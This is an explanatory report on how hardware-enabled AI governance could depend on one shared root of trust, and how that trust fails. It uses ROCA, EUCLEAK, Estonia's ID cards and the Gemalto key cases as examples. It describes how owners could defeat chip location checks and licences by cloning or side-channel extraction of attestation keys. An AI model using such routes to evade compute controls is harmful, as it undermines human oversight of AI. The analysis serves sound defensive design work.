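# The risk of one root of trust shared by every computing device

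## What a shared root of trust is and how it can fail

A root of trust is the key, circuit or piece of code that a computing device accepts without checking and uses to check everything else. Most current phones, laptops and servers contain one. A phone uses it to reject an operating system its maker never approved, and a rented server uses it to prove to a remote customer which software it is running. Devices share a root of trust when they all accept the same one, and whoever controls it can issue commands that all of them will accept.

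Some researchers and legislators want to use this machinery to enforce rules about artificial intelligence through features built into the chips that train and run AI models, an approach called hardware-enabled governance. Most proposals so far cover only data-centre chips. If governments extended them to all computing devices, a single stolen key, lost key or design flaw could make the rules unenforceable everywhere or switch the devices off.

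### Keys, signatures and certificates

A computer generates a private key and a public key together, as a pair of mathematically related numbers. The owner hides the private key and hands out the public key freely. Working back from the public key to the private one should take longer than any attacker can afford. A digital signature scheme then consists of three operations:

- KeyGen() produces a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*.
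- Sign(*sk*, *m*) takes a message *m* and produces a signature *s*.
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) returns "accept" or "reject".

Anyone who has *pk* can run Verify, but only someone with *sk* can produce an *s* that passes. If even one character of *m* changes, the old *s* fails. A device can therefore check its orders using *pk*, given some assurance that *pk* is the right one, without holding a secret of its own.

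Verify shows only that somebody applied *sk* to *m*. It cannot show who did so, whether they acted under duress, or whether the order was lawful. A thief with a copy of the key can produce signatures that pass Verify just as the owner's do.

A certificate is a signed message identifying the owner of a public key, such as "this public key belongs to chip 4711". The signer is a party whose own public key is already accepted by the device checking the certificate. That party may have a certificate from someone higher up, but the chain has to end at a key that no one else has certified. The device accepts that last key because the manufacturer built it in.

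Revocation means telling devices or services to stop accepting a key or certificate, usually because the private key has leaked. It works only on devices and services that receive the notice and have another key or certificate to accept instead. A web service can update its list of bad keys in minutes, but a chip with one permanent key may have no way to stop accepting it.

### How one device starts

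At the factory, the manufacturer permanently writes a public key, or a short fingerprint of it, into the chip, often by blowing microscopic fuses. This is called the fused key. When the device starts, the processor first runs the boot code, a small program stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. The boot code loads the firmware, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware. It then checks the firmware's signature against the fused key. If the signature passes, the firmware runs and checks the operating system in the same way before starting it, but nothing checks the boot code or the fused key.

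The UEFI Forum (2016), the industry body behind the firmware standard for PCs, considers unchangeable hardware the most secure place for that first check, but accepts that other methods can be effective. Mistakes this early can do lasting damage. TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021), a guide from an open-source firmware project, warns that unauthorised firmware can permanently disable a machine or install persistent malware.

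So far the device has been checking other people's signatures. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity and software, and an outside party checks it. During start-up, the device records a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. The outside party sends a fresh random number so nobody can replay an old answer. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprints, using an attestation key that should never leave the chip. The outside party then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

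Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already does most of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the chip's fused keys, firmware signature checks and attestation reports. The H100 also has a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner or operating system.

How far an attestation can be trusted depends on how well the chip protects the attestation key, as the practitioner's essay *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* explains. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each chip generate its own key pair. If a factory computer generates the key and copies it into the chip, somebody could have kept a copy.

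### What hardware-enabled governance would add

Ansari counts twenty proposed mechanisms, some of which (billing records, physical inspections) need no special chip. Location checks, licences and off-switches depend most on a root of trust.

For a location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge over the internet. The chip signs it with a private key unique to that chip, and the server measures the delay *t* before the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,500 kilometres. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. Delaying the replies only makes the chip look farther away, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume it is somewhere it isn't permitted. An owner who copies the private key into a second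 chip can defeat the check by keeping that chip in the permitted country and having it answer for the original. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could require new AI chips to securely attest their location in order to function at all.

A licence is a signed, time-limited permission without which the hardware stops or slows. In the design O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip holds the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify. It accepts a licence only if the signature is valid, the licence's device number matches the chip's, and the licence's serial number is no lower than that of the last licence it used. When the permitted amount of work runs out, the chip shuts down or throttles itself; one version Ansari cites drops to 1% of normal performance. Off-switches build the same need for permission into the chip's circuitry, so withholding permission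 disables the chip.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) concludes that whoever holds the key that signs licences is the governing authority. The chips will accept licences signed with that key, whichever regulator a statute names.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stresses that the components of this technology are already common: iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised apps, Google remotely verifies the chips in its data centres, and some multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's PC to combat cheating. But *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that location checks and offline licences do not exist on current hardware and cannot be retrofitted to chips that lack suitable firmware.

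Both can be right, and since then checking has advanced faster than enforcement. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, TechRadar reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool collects read-only data and adds cryptographic attestation on the two newest chip generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring on exported AI chips. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Act had been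 cleared for the annual defence bill but was not yet law.

### If every phone, car and router carried it

Most of these proposals would not cover every computing device. O'Gara and colleagues would govern only the highest-risk hardware and exempt products such as gaming processors. CNAS also focuses on data-centre chips, but allows for limited mechanisms on consumer graphics chips if export controls are ever extended to them. Vitalik Buterin (2025) says in *d/acc* that one advantage of his own scheme is that it avoids "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops".

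Licensing for AI chips could still be extended to ordinary computers fairly easily. O'Gara and colleagues concede that if people learn to train dangerous models on cheaper hardware, the number of chips that might need monitoring will grow. Many personal computers already check that their firmware is signed, and a licence would build on that check.

The jump in scale would be enormous. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, by the figure that O'Gara and colleagues quote, which is fewer than one in 400,000. (Many of the rest are simple parts that would never need a licence, so the ratio of governed devices would be less extreme.) The conditions change as well:

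- Inspectors can visit a few large data centres. They cannot visit every kitchen with a router in it, so the fallback of catching tampering by physical inspection mostly disappears.
- O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years for AI chips, which limits how long attackers can study one design. Cars stay on the road for far longer, and NIST notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware.
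- *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that even some AI systems lack a permanent network connection. Among ordinary devices that is routine, and each of them would have to fetch its licences somehow.
- A training run that stops can resume from its last saved state. A phone that stops cannot call an ambulance.

In a hypothetical fleet of one billion devices of all kinds, one authority holds one signing key, the private key whose signatures the devices accept as permission or instruction. It uses that key for licences, software updates and shutdown commands. Each licence names one device and lasts seven days, and a device without a valid licence stops. The authority must therefore sign about 1,650 licences a second, so it has to keep the key in equipment that answers requests day and night rather than in a vault.

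Nobody has proposed exactly this, but the closest published scheme is probably Buterin's, in which industrial AI hardware keeps running only if it receives signatures from three international bodies every week. The signatures are the same for every device, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all the others. Three signatures a week are far easier to protect than 1,650 a second, but if one body fails to sign, every machine stops at once.

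### Four ways it can go wrong

In *evasion*, forged permissions free devices from the rules. Someone who copies the example fleet's signing key can write a licence for any device, valid for a century. Someone without the key might find a bug in the code that checks licences, or tamper with the meter that counts usage. The devices keep working normally, and their owners are better off and have no reason to report anything. An authority could lose control of a large share of its fleet this way and find out late.

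In a *hijack*, an attacker uses forged commands to control or disable devices, and their owners are the victims. With a stolen signing key, the attacker can send a shutdown command to a hospital's computers or a signed update to every car, and the signature will pass each device's check. The damage may also outlast the theft, since malicious firmware can persist and interfere with later repairs. O'Gara and colleagues worry about this even where the monitoring agency behaves perfectly, because having such power makes the agency a target.

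*Loss of authority* occurs when the key is destroyed or unreachable, so nobody can authorise anything. It can happen without an attacker, through a fire, a forgotten passphrase with no backup, or a war that cuts off the building. If the example fleet's renewals are spread evenly over the week, about 143 million devices stop each day, roughly six million an hour, and after seven days all of them have stopped. Nobody can send an update that makes the devices accept a new key, because the old key would have to sign it. Buterin's scheme uses the absence of a signature to pause AI development in an emergency, but the hardware cannot distinguish a deliberate pause from an accident. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for schemes that need several parties' approval.

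*Forced revocation* happens when the authority withdraws a key that still works but should no longer be trusted. Honest devices then lose their trusted status along with dishonest ones. Suspicion of theft can be enough to force this, because it is hard to prove that nobody copied a key. Attestation keys can be revoked in the same way. If researchers find a way to extract them from one model of chip, services may stop trusting every chip of that model, including those that nobody has tampered with. The problem is especially bad in the example fleet because its devices have no second key. The authority must either leave a stolen key in force, which allows evasion and hijack, or withdraw it and stop a billion devices.

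Reducing the risk of one of these failures can make another worse. Keeping a single copy of the key in one safe makes it harder to steal but easier to lose, while keeping five copies in five countries makes it harder to lose but easier to steal. Shortening the licence limits how long a smuggled device keeps working, but also gives the authority less time to recover from a fire.

### What exactly the devices share

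"Shared root of trust" can mean sharing a secret or sharing a design, and a breach spreads differently in each case.

If each of a billion devices has its own secret, such as an attestation key, an attacker who extracts one secret has broken one device and must repeat the work for the next. The attacker can also load the stolen key into any number of counterfeit machines, which then all present the same identity. But a service that sees one identity in two places can revoke that key without affecting the other devices.

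All the devices rely on the same secret signing key. They hold only the matching public key, so taking a phone apart reveals nothing useful, and an attacker has to go after the authority that holds the secret key. An attacker who succeeds can compromise every device without extra work on each one. The manufacturer's key for certifying attestation keys carries a similar risk, since a thief could use it to certify chips that do not exist. Putting the same secret inside every device, as a designer might do to save money, would be worse still, because a billion people would hold a copy and one good laboratory could extract and publish it.

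Devices that share only a design have the same circuit or code, and therefore the same mistakes, but no secret in common. Engineers call such a population a monoculture, and they call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many supposedly separate parts fail together. How many devices a design flaw exposes depends mostly on how an attacker reaches it. If the attack takes an hour with each chip on a laboratory bench, one bench would need more than 100,000 years to work through the example fleet. Ansari therefore considers it implausible that even a state would probe thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which then goes out with a whole production run. An attack that works over a network can compromise almost as many devices as a stolen signing key can.

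O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that one successful attack works on only a fraction of all chips. With four equally common designs, a flaw in one would expose 250 million devices in the example fleet instead of a billion. This is worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the signing key, which all four designs would still trust.

Giving each device its own secret key does not always prevent a shared failure. If every chip runs the same faulty key generator, an attacker may be able to calculate private keys from public ones without touching any device. The ROCA flaw made this possible for Estonia's identity cards.

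## Generating keys: the ROCA flaw and Estonia's identity cards

In January 2017 a team of mostly Czech and Slovak researchers found a fault in the key generator of a popular security chip made by the German company Infineon. Infineon's customers had built the chip into laptops, security tokens and access cards, and Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards containing it. The researchers named the flaw ROCA, short for Return of Coppersmith's Attack.

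### Infineon's shortcut

The Estonian cards used RSA, a widely used signature scheme. To make an RSA key, a device:

1. picks two large random primes, *p* and *q*;
2. calculates *N* = *p*·*q* and *φ* = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1);
3. picks a number *e* that has no factor in common with *φ*;
4. finds the number *d* for which *e*·*d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *φ*.

The public key is the pair (*e*, *N*) and the private key is *d*. With toy primes 5 and 11, *N* is 55 and *φ* is 40, and choosing *e* = 3 gives *d* = 27. To sign the message 2, the owner raises it to the power 27 and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 18. Anyone can check this signature by cubing 18 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

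An attacker who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can calculate *d* as the owner did. In a 2,048-bit key, the two primes have 1,024 bits each, or about 308 decimal digits. If the primes are chosen properly at random, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from *N*.

The usual way to find a prime is to draw random numbers and test each one until a prime turns up. Only about one number in 700 of the size needed is prime, and the tests are slow on a smart card's small processor. Infineon therefore offered a faster method called Fast Prime. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the method's foundations date from 2000, and the company began using it about ten years later "after thorough reviews".

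Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the method without seeing any of the code, purely from statistical oddities in the keys. Every prime had the form

*p* = *k*·*M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. For 2,048-bit keys, *M* is always the product of the first 126 primes, 2 × 3 × 5 × … × 701. Only *k* and *a* differ from one prime to the next.

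No number of this form is divisible by any of those 126 primes, because no power of 65537 is. Roughly eleven in twelve random numbers are divisible by at least one of these primes, so the chip avoided many candidates that could not be prime.

This method made the primes less random. *M* is 971 bits long, which leaves about 53 bits for *k* in a 1,024-bit prime. The powers of 65537 take about 2^256 different values mod *M*, so *a* adds about 256 bits. The prime therefore has about 309 bits of randomness, compared with more than 1,000 for a prime found by random trial.

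In 2006, Joye and Paillier had published a similar but safe method that achieves most of the same saving and starts each search from a fresh random number. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) guessed that Infineon had oversimplified this kind of method by leaving out the random start. The ROCA researchers confirmed that the chip was generating bare powers of one fixed number.

### From the public key to the private key

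The loss of randomness alone would not have broken the keys, because nobody can try 2^309 possibilities. The attack depends on the pattern in the possibilities that remain.

Don Coppersmith had found an algorithm that quickly recovers a prime factor *p* when about half its bits are known. Here, a correct guess at *a* would reveal the remainder of *p* after division by *M*. The algorithm can use that remainder in place of known bits, which leaves only *k*, a small number, to find.

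The algorithm starts from an expression whose value at *k* is a multiple of the unknown *p*. It combines many such expressions into one whose value at *k* must be both a multiple of *p* and smaller than *p*. That value must be zero, so *k* is a solution to an ordinary equation that standard methods can solve.

Guessing *a* directly would take about 2^255 attempts. But Coppersmith's algorithm needs only about 512 known bits, and *M* supplies 971. Nemec and colleagues therefore replaced *M* with a 552-bit divisor of it, chosen so that the powers of 65537 repeat much sooner. That cut the work to about 21 billion guesses at 0.212 seconds each, or 141 years on a single processor core. A thousand cores would finish in under two months, and on average an attacker would need only half that time.

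The same pattern shows up in the public key. When a normal *N* is divided by 11, the remainder is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, but with an Infineon key it is always 1 or 10. Nemec and colleagues could recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds by combining such checks, which helps owners find their bad keys and attackers choose targets.

### The price of one key and the price of a fleet

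Nemec and colleagues estimated these worst-case costs of breaking one key:

| Key length | Time on one core | Rented computing | Electricity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1,024 bits | 97.1 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2,048 bits | 140.8 years | $40,305 | $944 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.84 × 10^25 years | $8.13 × 10^27 | $1.90 × 10^26 |
| 4,096 bits | 1.28 billion years | $366 billion | $8.58 billion |

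3,072-bit keys are harder to break than 4,096-bit ones. The library used the same *M* for 3,072-bit keys as for 2,048-bit keys, so the attacker knows a smaller share of each prime.

Estonia's cards had 2,048-bit keys. In *ROCA*, the web page announcing the flaw, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated that breaking one such key would cost $20,000 to $40,000. At that rate, breaking one key on each of 760,000 cards would cost about $15 billion to $30 billion.

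Estonian officials used a higher figure, €60 billion, to argue that large-scale vote fraud was inconceivable. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) traces this figure to an unnamed expert in a report by the state broadcaster. The figure assumes a cost of €80,000 per card, which SecurityWeek attributes to an early version of the attack. Bernstein and Lange put the real cost thousands of times lower, which would bring the total to tens of millions of euros at most. They also pointed out that a fraudster could swing a vote by attacking far fewer than all the cards.

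Whether or not attacking all the cards would have cost billions, an attacker had to pay to break each card's key separately, whereas a shared signing key would have to be broken only once. Suppose the authority for the hypothetical billion-device fleet had used Infineon's library to generate a 2,048-bit signing key. An attacker could then gain control of every device for $40,000, or four thousandths of a cent per device.

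Estonia's first emergency measure would not protect a shared root of trust either. Estonia restricted access to the database of citizens' public keys, because an attacker needs a public key to start. But anyone who bought a governed phone could read the authority's public key from it.

A careful authority would probably choose a longer key, and the published attack is infeasible against 4,096-bit keys. That safety would have been partly luck, because the longer keys have the same defect and Nemec and colleagues could not rule out a better attack. They checked high-level signing keys for the pattern and found none with it among 173 root certificates trusted by web browsers, 1,869 intermediate certificates, or the certificates that countries use to sign passport data.

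The flaw also threatened attestation. Ten of the 41 laptops the ROCA researchers sampled had a vulnerable Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that signs a PC's attestations. An attacker who calculates the TPM's attestation key can sign a clean report for a machine running malicious software. The researchers warned that the TPM's permanent identity key might also be vulnerable, but Infineon says those keys were safe because it made them in the factory with the slower method.

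### What the certifiers missed

The affected devices included some validated under FIPS 140-2, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and some certified at level EAL 5+ under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories evaluate security products. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of such certificates, traces the Estonian chip to a French certificate issued in 2013. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, had also certified the software library, and Infineon says no mathematical weakness was found during certification.

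The flaw could be detected from the chip's output alone. For twenty sound keys, the chance that every *N* leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11 is one in 95 trillion. An evaluator who had generated twenty keys and tried this division would have known something was wrong. A research paper described the odd distribution in August 2016, months before anyone turned it into an attack. Checking the random number generator would not have revealed the flaw, because the generator worked properly and a later step weakened the keys.

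Secrecy made the flaw harder to find. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied the library without source code even for certification, and that designs score higher in certification if they are hard for attackers to obtain. Secrecy slows some attackers, though Bernstein and Lange needed only a week to build a working attack from the partial details in the October announcement. It also keeps out independent mathematicians who might have objected to a fixed 65537.

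Testing keys from real devices can catch faults that laboratory tests miss. *DROIDCCT* (2026) ran sixteen tests on 505 million RSA keys and found 94 weak ones. Some came from a faulty version of StrongBox, the Android feature that keeps keys in separate secure hardware. Google had already fixed that fault. A sample of twenty keys would have revealed ROCA, but a fault that weakens only a few keys in half a billion will probably appear only when someone checks keys from all the devices in use.

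This kind of flaw is easy to avoid in an authority's signing key. An authority may generate one key in ten years and can wait an hour for it, so it has no reason to use a shortcut designed for smart cards. It can also run every known test on the public key before building it into any device. Nemec and colleagues also recommend having two or more independent implementations generate the key jointly, so that a mistake in one doesn't weaken the key.

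Choosing where to generate device keys is harder. The ROCA flaw was in the step that O'Gara and colleagues recommend, in which each chip generates its own key. The ROCA researchers suggested that owners of vulnerable chips instead generate the key on an ordinary computer and import it. Both methods require trust, so a designer has to decide whether a bad generator or a dishonest factory is more likely.

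### Estonia from February to December 2017

Estonia had issued cards with the Infineon chip since October 2014. People used them to log in and to sign documents for close to 5,000 public and private services, and could also vote with them. Many of these services no longer accepted a handwritten signature or a visit in person instead.

The researchers told Infineon on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before announcing the flaw. Estonia then missed at least one warning. The newspaper Postimees reported that Austria had withdrawn every certificate that one provider had issued before 9 June and had written to Estonia about it. But Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) initially decided that the problem didn't concern its cards. A representative of Gemalto, which manufactured the cards, claimed to have told Estonia in June. Officials replied that the information had been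 very vague.

RIA learned of the flaw from the researchers on 30 August, 210 days after Infineon did, and disclosed it publicly within a week. RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) called the risk theoretical and announced the restrictions on the public-key database. By then the researchers had looked up the keys of 130,152 randomly chosen citizens, and others could have done the same. The researchers found that 55% of the keys were vulnerable; the rest included keys generated outside the chip.

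Municipal elections with online voting were approaching, and slides by Past and Virunurm, two RIA employees, place the update after them. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts close to the crisis, describes a race to finish the repair before the scientific paper was due out on 30 October.

Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, estimated in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that making new cards would have taken at least a year. Estonia could not import better keys onto the existing cards, because legally binding signatures required keys that the card had generated itself and never released. The chip also could not generate 3,072-bit RSA keys.

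But the chip also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which doesn't use RSA primes. The engineers chose a curve called P-384, mainly because operating systems and applications already supported it. Estonia's phone-based identity service had moved to elliptic curves some years earlier, so much of the surrounding software was ready.

Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet, which it had used to replace badly coded certificates. Cybernetica calls distribution the main weak point because the system could not handle so many cards at once. RIA released the update on 25 October and began active updating on 31 October, and technical problems appeared immediately.

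On 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, before most holders could update them. For the first weekend, about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, including doctors and officials, could renew first. Other holders could still show the card as identification or use it to collect a prescription, but could not use it online.

By 8 December about 327,000 cards had new certificates, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). That left 433,000 cards, or 57%, without them five weeks after the suspension. RIA planned to revoke any that still lacked them on 1 April 2018.

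This was the kind of forced revocation described earlier. Estonia carried it out about as well as anyone could hope, but it still locked hundreds of thousands of legitimate users out for weeks. They had other ways to prove who they were, but a computer that needs a valid certificate to run would have stopped working, and its owner might have needed that same computer to download the update.

Older signatures remained valid because Estonian law requires a time stamp on every binding digital signature, so people could show that they had signed a document before the flaw became known. A governance scheme could time-stamp attestations in the same way, to keep old ones useful after revoking the key that signed them.

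At about the same time, Spanish police deactivated the certificates on identity cards produced since April 2015, and a Spanish news site estimated that this could affect more than 17 million cards, IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reported. That is more than twenty times Estonia's number, but Estonia had more at stake because so much of daily life there depended on the card.

RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says that only Estonia had built a way for holders to renew their cards from home, and that it could suspend certificates where other countries had to revoke them. A suspension can be reversed, so a mistaken one does less harm.

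### Lessons and complaints

RIA concluded that the official warning channels had failed. They were designed for incidents that had already caused damage, which excluded a mathematical weakness that nobody had visibly exploited. RIA also admitted that the country would have suffered much more if the card had not contained several cryptographic libraries. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had included the elliptic-curve code in anticipation of ROCA, so a designer who wants the same fallback should specify it in advance.

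Public vulnerability records were little help to anyone who had missed the private warnings. *sec-certs* found that the ROCA entry in the main US database listed mostly laptops with affected TPMs and left out smart cards. An agency that searched the database for its own cards could easily have concluded that they were safe.

EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticised what the authorities told the public. According to its *Estonian eID article* (2017), the authorities said on 5 September that the risk did not justify cancelling cards, and on 16 October that the card was still safe. On 30 October RIA recommended updating, and on 2 November it announced that it would block every affected card. Some of these changes probably reflect new information, including the publication of the attack. But the cards were just as weak in September as in November, and people who trusted the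 early statements lost two months in which they might have arranged an alternative.

The authorities said they had no evidence of misuse. An attacker can do the whole calculation on a distant computer and leave no trace on the card, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. Bernstein and Lange guessed that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and were quietly exploiting it. They offered no direct evidence, and their guess is hard to disprove.

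Arnis Paršovs, a security researcher at the University of Tartu, told the university that Estonia does not investigate its identity-card incidents thoroughly enough, and that the same or very similar incidents have happened again.

Former president Toomas Ilves argued that Estonia looked bad mainly because it was open about the flaw, while other countries and companies with the same chips kept quiet. He has a point about how widespread the flaw was, as RIA later put the worldwide total at a billion chips or more, although the ROCA researchers' paper claimed only "at least tens of millions" of devices.

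### EUCLEAK

Estonia resolved its problem in 2017 by switching its cards to elliptic-curve keys, but Infineon's elliptic-curve code also had a serious flaw. Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab disclosed it in 2024 under the name EUCLEAK. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of the Common Criteria.

The flaw is in ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature scheme. For each signature the chip draws a fresh secret number *u* and calculates

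*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *u* mod *n*

where *d* is the private key and *s*, *h*, *r* and *n* are all available to whoever checks the signature. Anyone who learns *u* can therefore solve for *d*. Dividing by *u* took Infineon's code a different length of time depending on the numbers involved, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the difference.

Roche worked out the attack on an old programmable card with a similar chip, then used it to extract the private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to websites. The extraction required only a few minutes of measurements next to the chip. As far as NinjaLab knows, the flaw affects all Infineon security chips that run the library, including TPMs, but it had not tested the attack on products such as passports and cars.

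EUCLEAK did less damage than ROCA could have because the attacker must get hold of each device and measure it with expensive equipment. A ROCA attacker can download thousands of public keys and work on them remotely and in parallel. NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since an affected one still protects against phishing far better than no key.

That advice assumes that the device's owner wants to keep its key secret. With a governed AI chip, the owner may be the attacker. A company that wants to fake its chip's location has the chip in its own building, and can buy the equipment and spend months on the measurements. A flaw like EUCLEAK would let it copy the attestation key and defeat the location check. It would not let the company command anyone else's chips, unless the authority kept its signing key in a vulnerable chip and someone could get a few minutes of unsupervised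 access to that chip.

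## Guarding keys at the manufacturer

Even a perfectly random key is useless once an attacker has a copy, and a factory offers many chances to make one. The manufacturer's signing keys and the devices' own secrets both pass through it, and the people who might hold a copy change from step to step:

| Step | Who may hold a copy | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a signing key | The manufacturer | Specialised hardware and a witnessed procedure |
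| Giving a device its own key | The chip, and perhaps a factory computer | A rule that the chip must generate the key |
| Delivering devices | The customer, if the device's secret is a shared one, and anyone who intercepts it | Encryption in transit |
| Signing firmware | Developers and contractors, if the key is an ordinary file | Separate systems for writing code and signing it |
| Backup | Whoever can reach and decrypt the backup | Encryption, with the decryption key split between several people |
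| Destruction | Anyone who kept an old copy | Witnessed erasure, and devices that stop accepting the key |

### Hardware security modules and key ceremonies

A hardware security module is a hardened computer that generates keys and signs with them but never releases them in readable form. Other computers send it messages and get signatures back. Many models erase their keys if someone opens the case.

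A key ceremony is the scripted, witnessed meeting at which staff create an important key. For the hypothetical billion-device fleet, staff might take a new module from a sealed bag, compare its serial number with the purchase record and connect it to a computer that has never been online. Several people would each insert a smart card, so nobody could start the module alone. The module would generate the key and export an encrypted backup for a second site. Someone would then read out the public key's fingerprint, and the witnesses would write it down. Anyone can later compare that note with the fingerprint fused into a device bought from a shop.

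To restore the backup, a set number of people (say three of five) would have to bring their pieces of the decryption key. The module still holds the whole signing key, though a threshold signature scheme would avoid keeping it in one place.

A module prevents an intruder from copying the key but not from misusing it. The example fleet needs 1,650 licences a second, too many for people to approve individually, so the module has to sign them automatically. An intruder who controlled the licence server for an hour could therefore have it sign almost six million forged licences. The authority could program the module to refuse any licence longer than seven days, so that the forgeries would at least expire. It should also keep a different key, in a second module, for updates and shutdown commands. These are rare enough that the second module can stay switched off in a vault until several people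 agree to use it.

### Injecting keys into chips

Estonia's contract with Gemalto required each identity card to generate its own private key, rather than have a factory computer inject one.

In February 2017, the Tartu researcher Arnis Paršovs told RIA that he had found two cards with the same public key. Two properly working cards would practically never generate the same key. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that Cybernetica then tested the public keys statistically and concluded that 74,581 cards almost certainly had keys generated outside the chip. Police offices had renewed these cards on machines that Gemalto had set up. Cybernetica's Arne Ansper guessed that Gemalto wanted to save time, because a card can take minutes to generate a key.

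*Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Paršovs, 2020) reports that in several cases different people's cards contained the same private key, so the holders could impersonate each other. A separate manufacturing fault corrupted some public keys, and one of them fully revealed its private key.

Nobody knows whether anyone kept copies of the injected keys, and Ansper doubted that even a thorough investigation could find out. Someone with a copy could sign as the cardholder without the card or its PIN. The authorities knew of no misuse but decided to cancel the certificates of the roughly 12,500 affected cards still valid, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. The police later sued Gemalto for €152 million, according to ERR News's *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*. Gemalto denied any breach of contract.

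The only control in this case was a clause in the contract. A police audit found that the police did not know Gemalto was generating keys outside the chips, even though it was doing so in police offices. Checking every new public key for duplicates would have taken almost no effort and would have revealed the problem years earlier.

These cards were older than the ones with the ROCA flaw, so Estonia went from cards whose keys were generated outside the chip to cards with a flawed key generator inside it. A dishonest manufacturer can also cheat when keys are generated on the chip. *Identity Card Key Generation in the Malicious Card Issuer Model* (Paršovs, 2014) lists other ways to do so, such as making the random number generator predictable or having the card leak its key through its signatures. Both would work on a card that never exports a key.

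### Sending keys to customers

Gemalto was also the world's largest maker of SIM cards, producing about two billion a year. Each SIM contains a secret key, and the phone network keeps a copy so it can recognise the phone and encrypt its calls. The SIM maker must therefore send the network operator a file of keys with every batch of cards.

The Intercept (2015) published documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden that describe how GCHQ and NSA, the British and American intelligence agencies, sought these files. GCHQ searched the private emails of people who worked for SIM makers and operators. Many SIM makers sent keys by email or file transfer with weak encryption, or occasionally none. In one two-week trial, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. With a SIM's key, an agency could decrypt that phone's calls, including calls it had recorded earlier, and leave no trace on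 the network.

How far the agencies got inside Gemalto is disputed. GCHQ staff wrote on one slide that they "believe we have their entire network". Six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) accepted that an operation had probably taken place, but said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it stored no SIM keys. It added that it had never sold cards to the Somali operator from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys. It also pointed to a table in the leaked documents that attributed only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges to SIM suppliers.

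Six days is a short time to investigate events almost five years old, and skilled intruders may leave little evidence. But in both accounts, the agencies targeted keys in transit, and properly encrypting the files seems to have protected them. GCHQ's automated collection failed against Pakistani networks, which Gemalto says were using its secure transfer system.

Gemalto also claimed that stolen keys endangered only second-generation (2G) phones. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that spies have other ways into 2G calls but would need stolen keys for the newer networks, which Gemalto had called safe.

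A governance scheme can avoid sending secret keys by having each chip generate its own attestation key, so that only the public half has to leave the factory.

### Keeping copies after delivery

The security company RSA, which shares its name with the signature scheme, sold SecurID tokens. These small devices display a new login code at regular intervals. The token calculates each code from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's server has the same seed and checks the code by repeating the calculation.

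Intruders broke into RSA in March 2011. RSA did not say publicly at the time what they had taken, but sources close to the company told Ars Technica that the stolen data included token seeds, according to Darknet (2011). RSA had apparently kept the seeds of tokens it had already sold. Anyone with a token's seed can calculate its codes, leaving only the user's password to protect the account.

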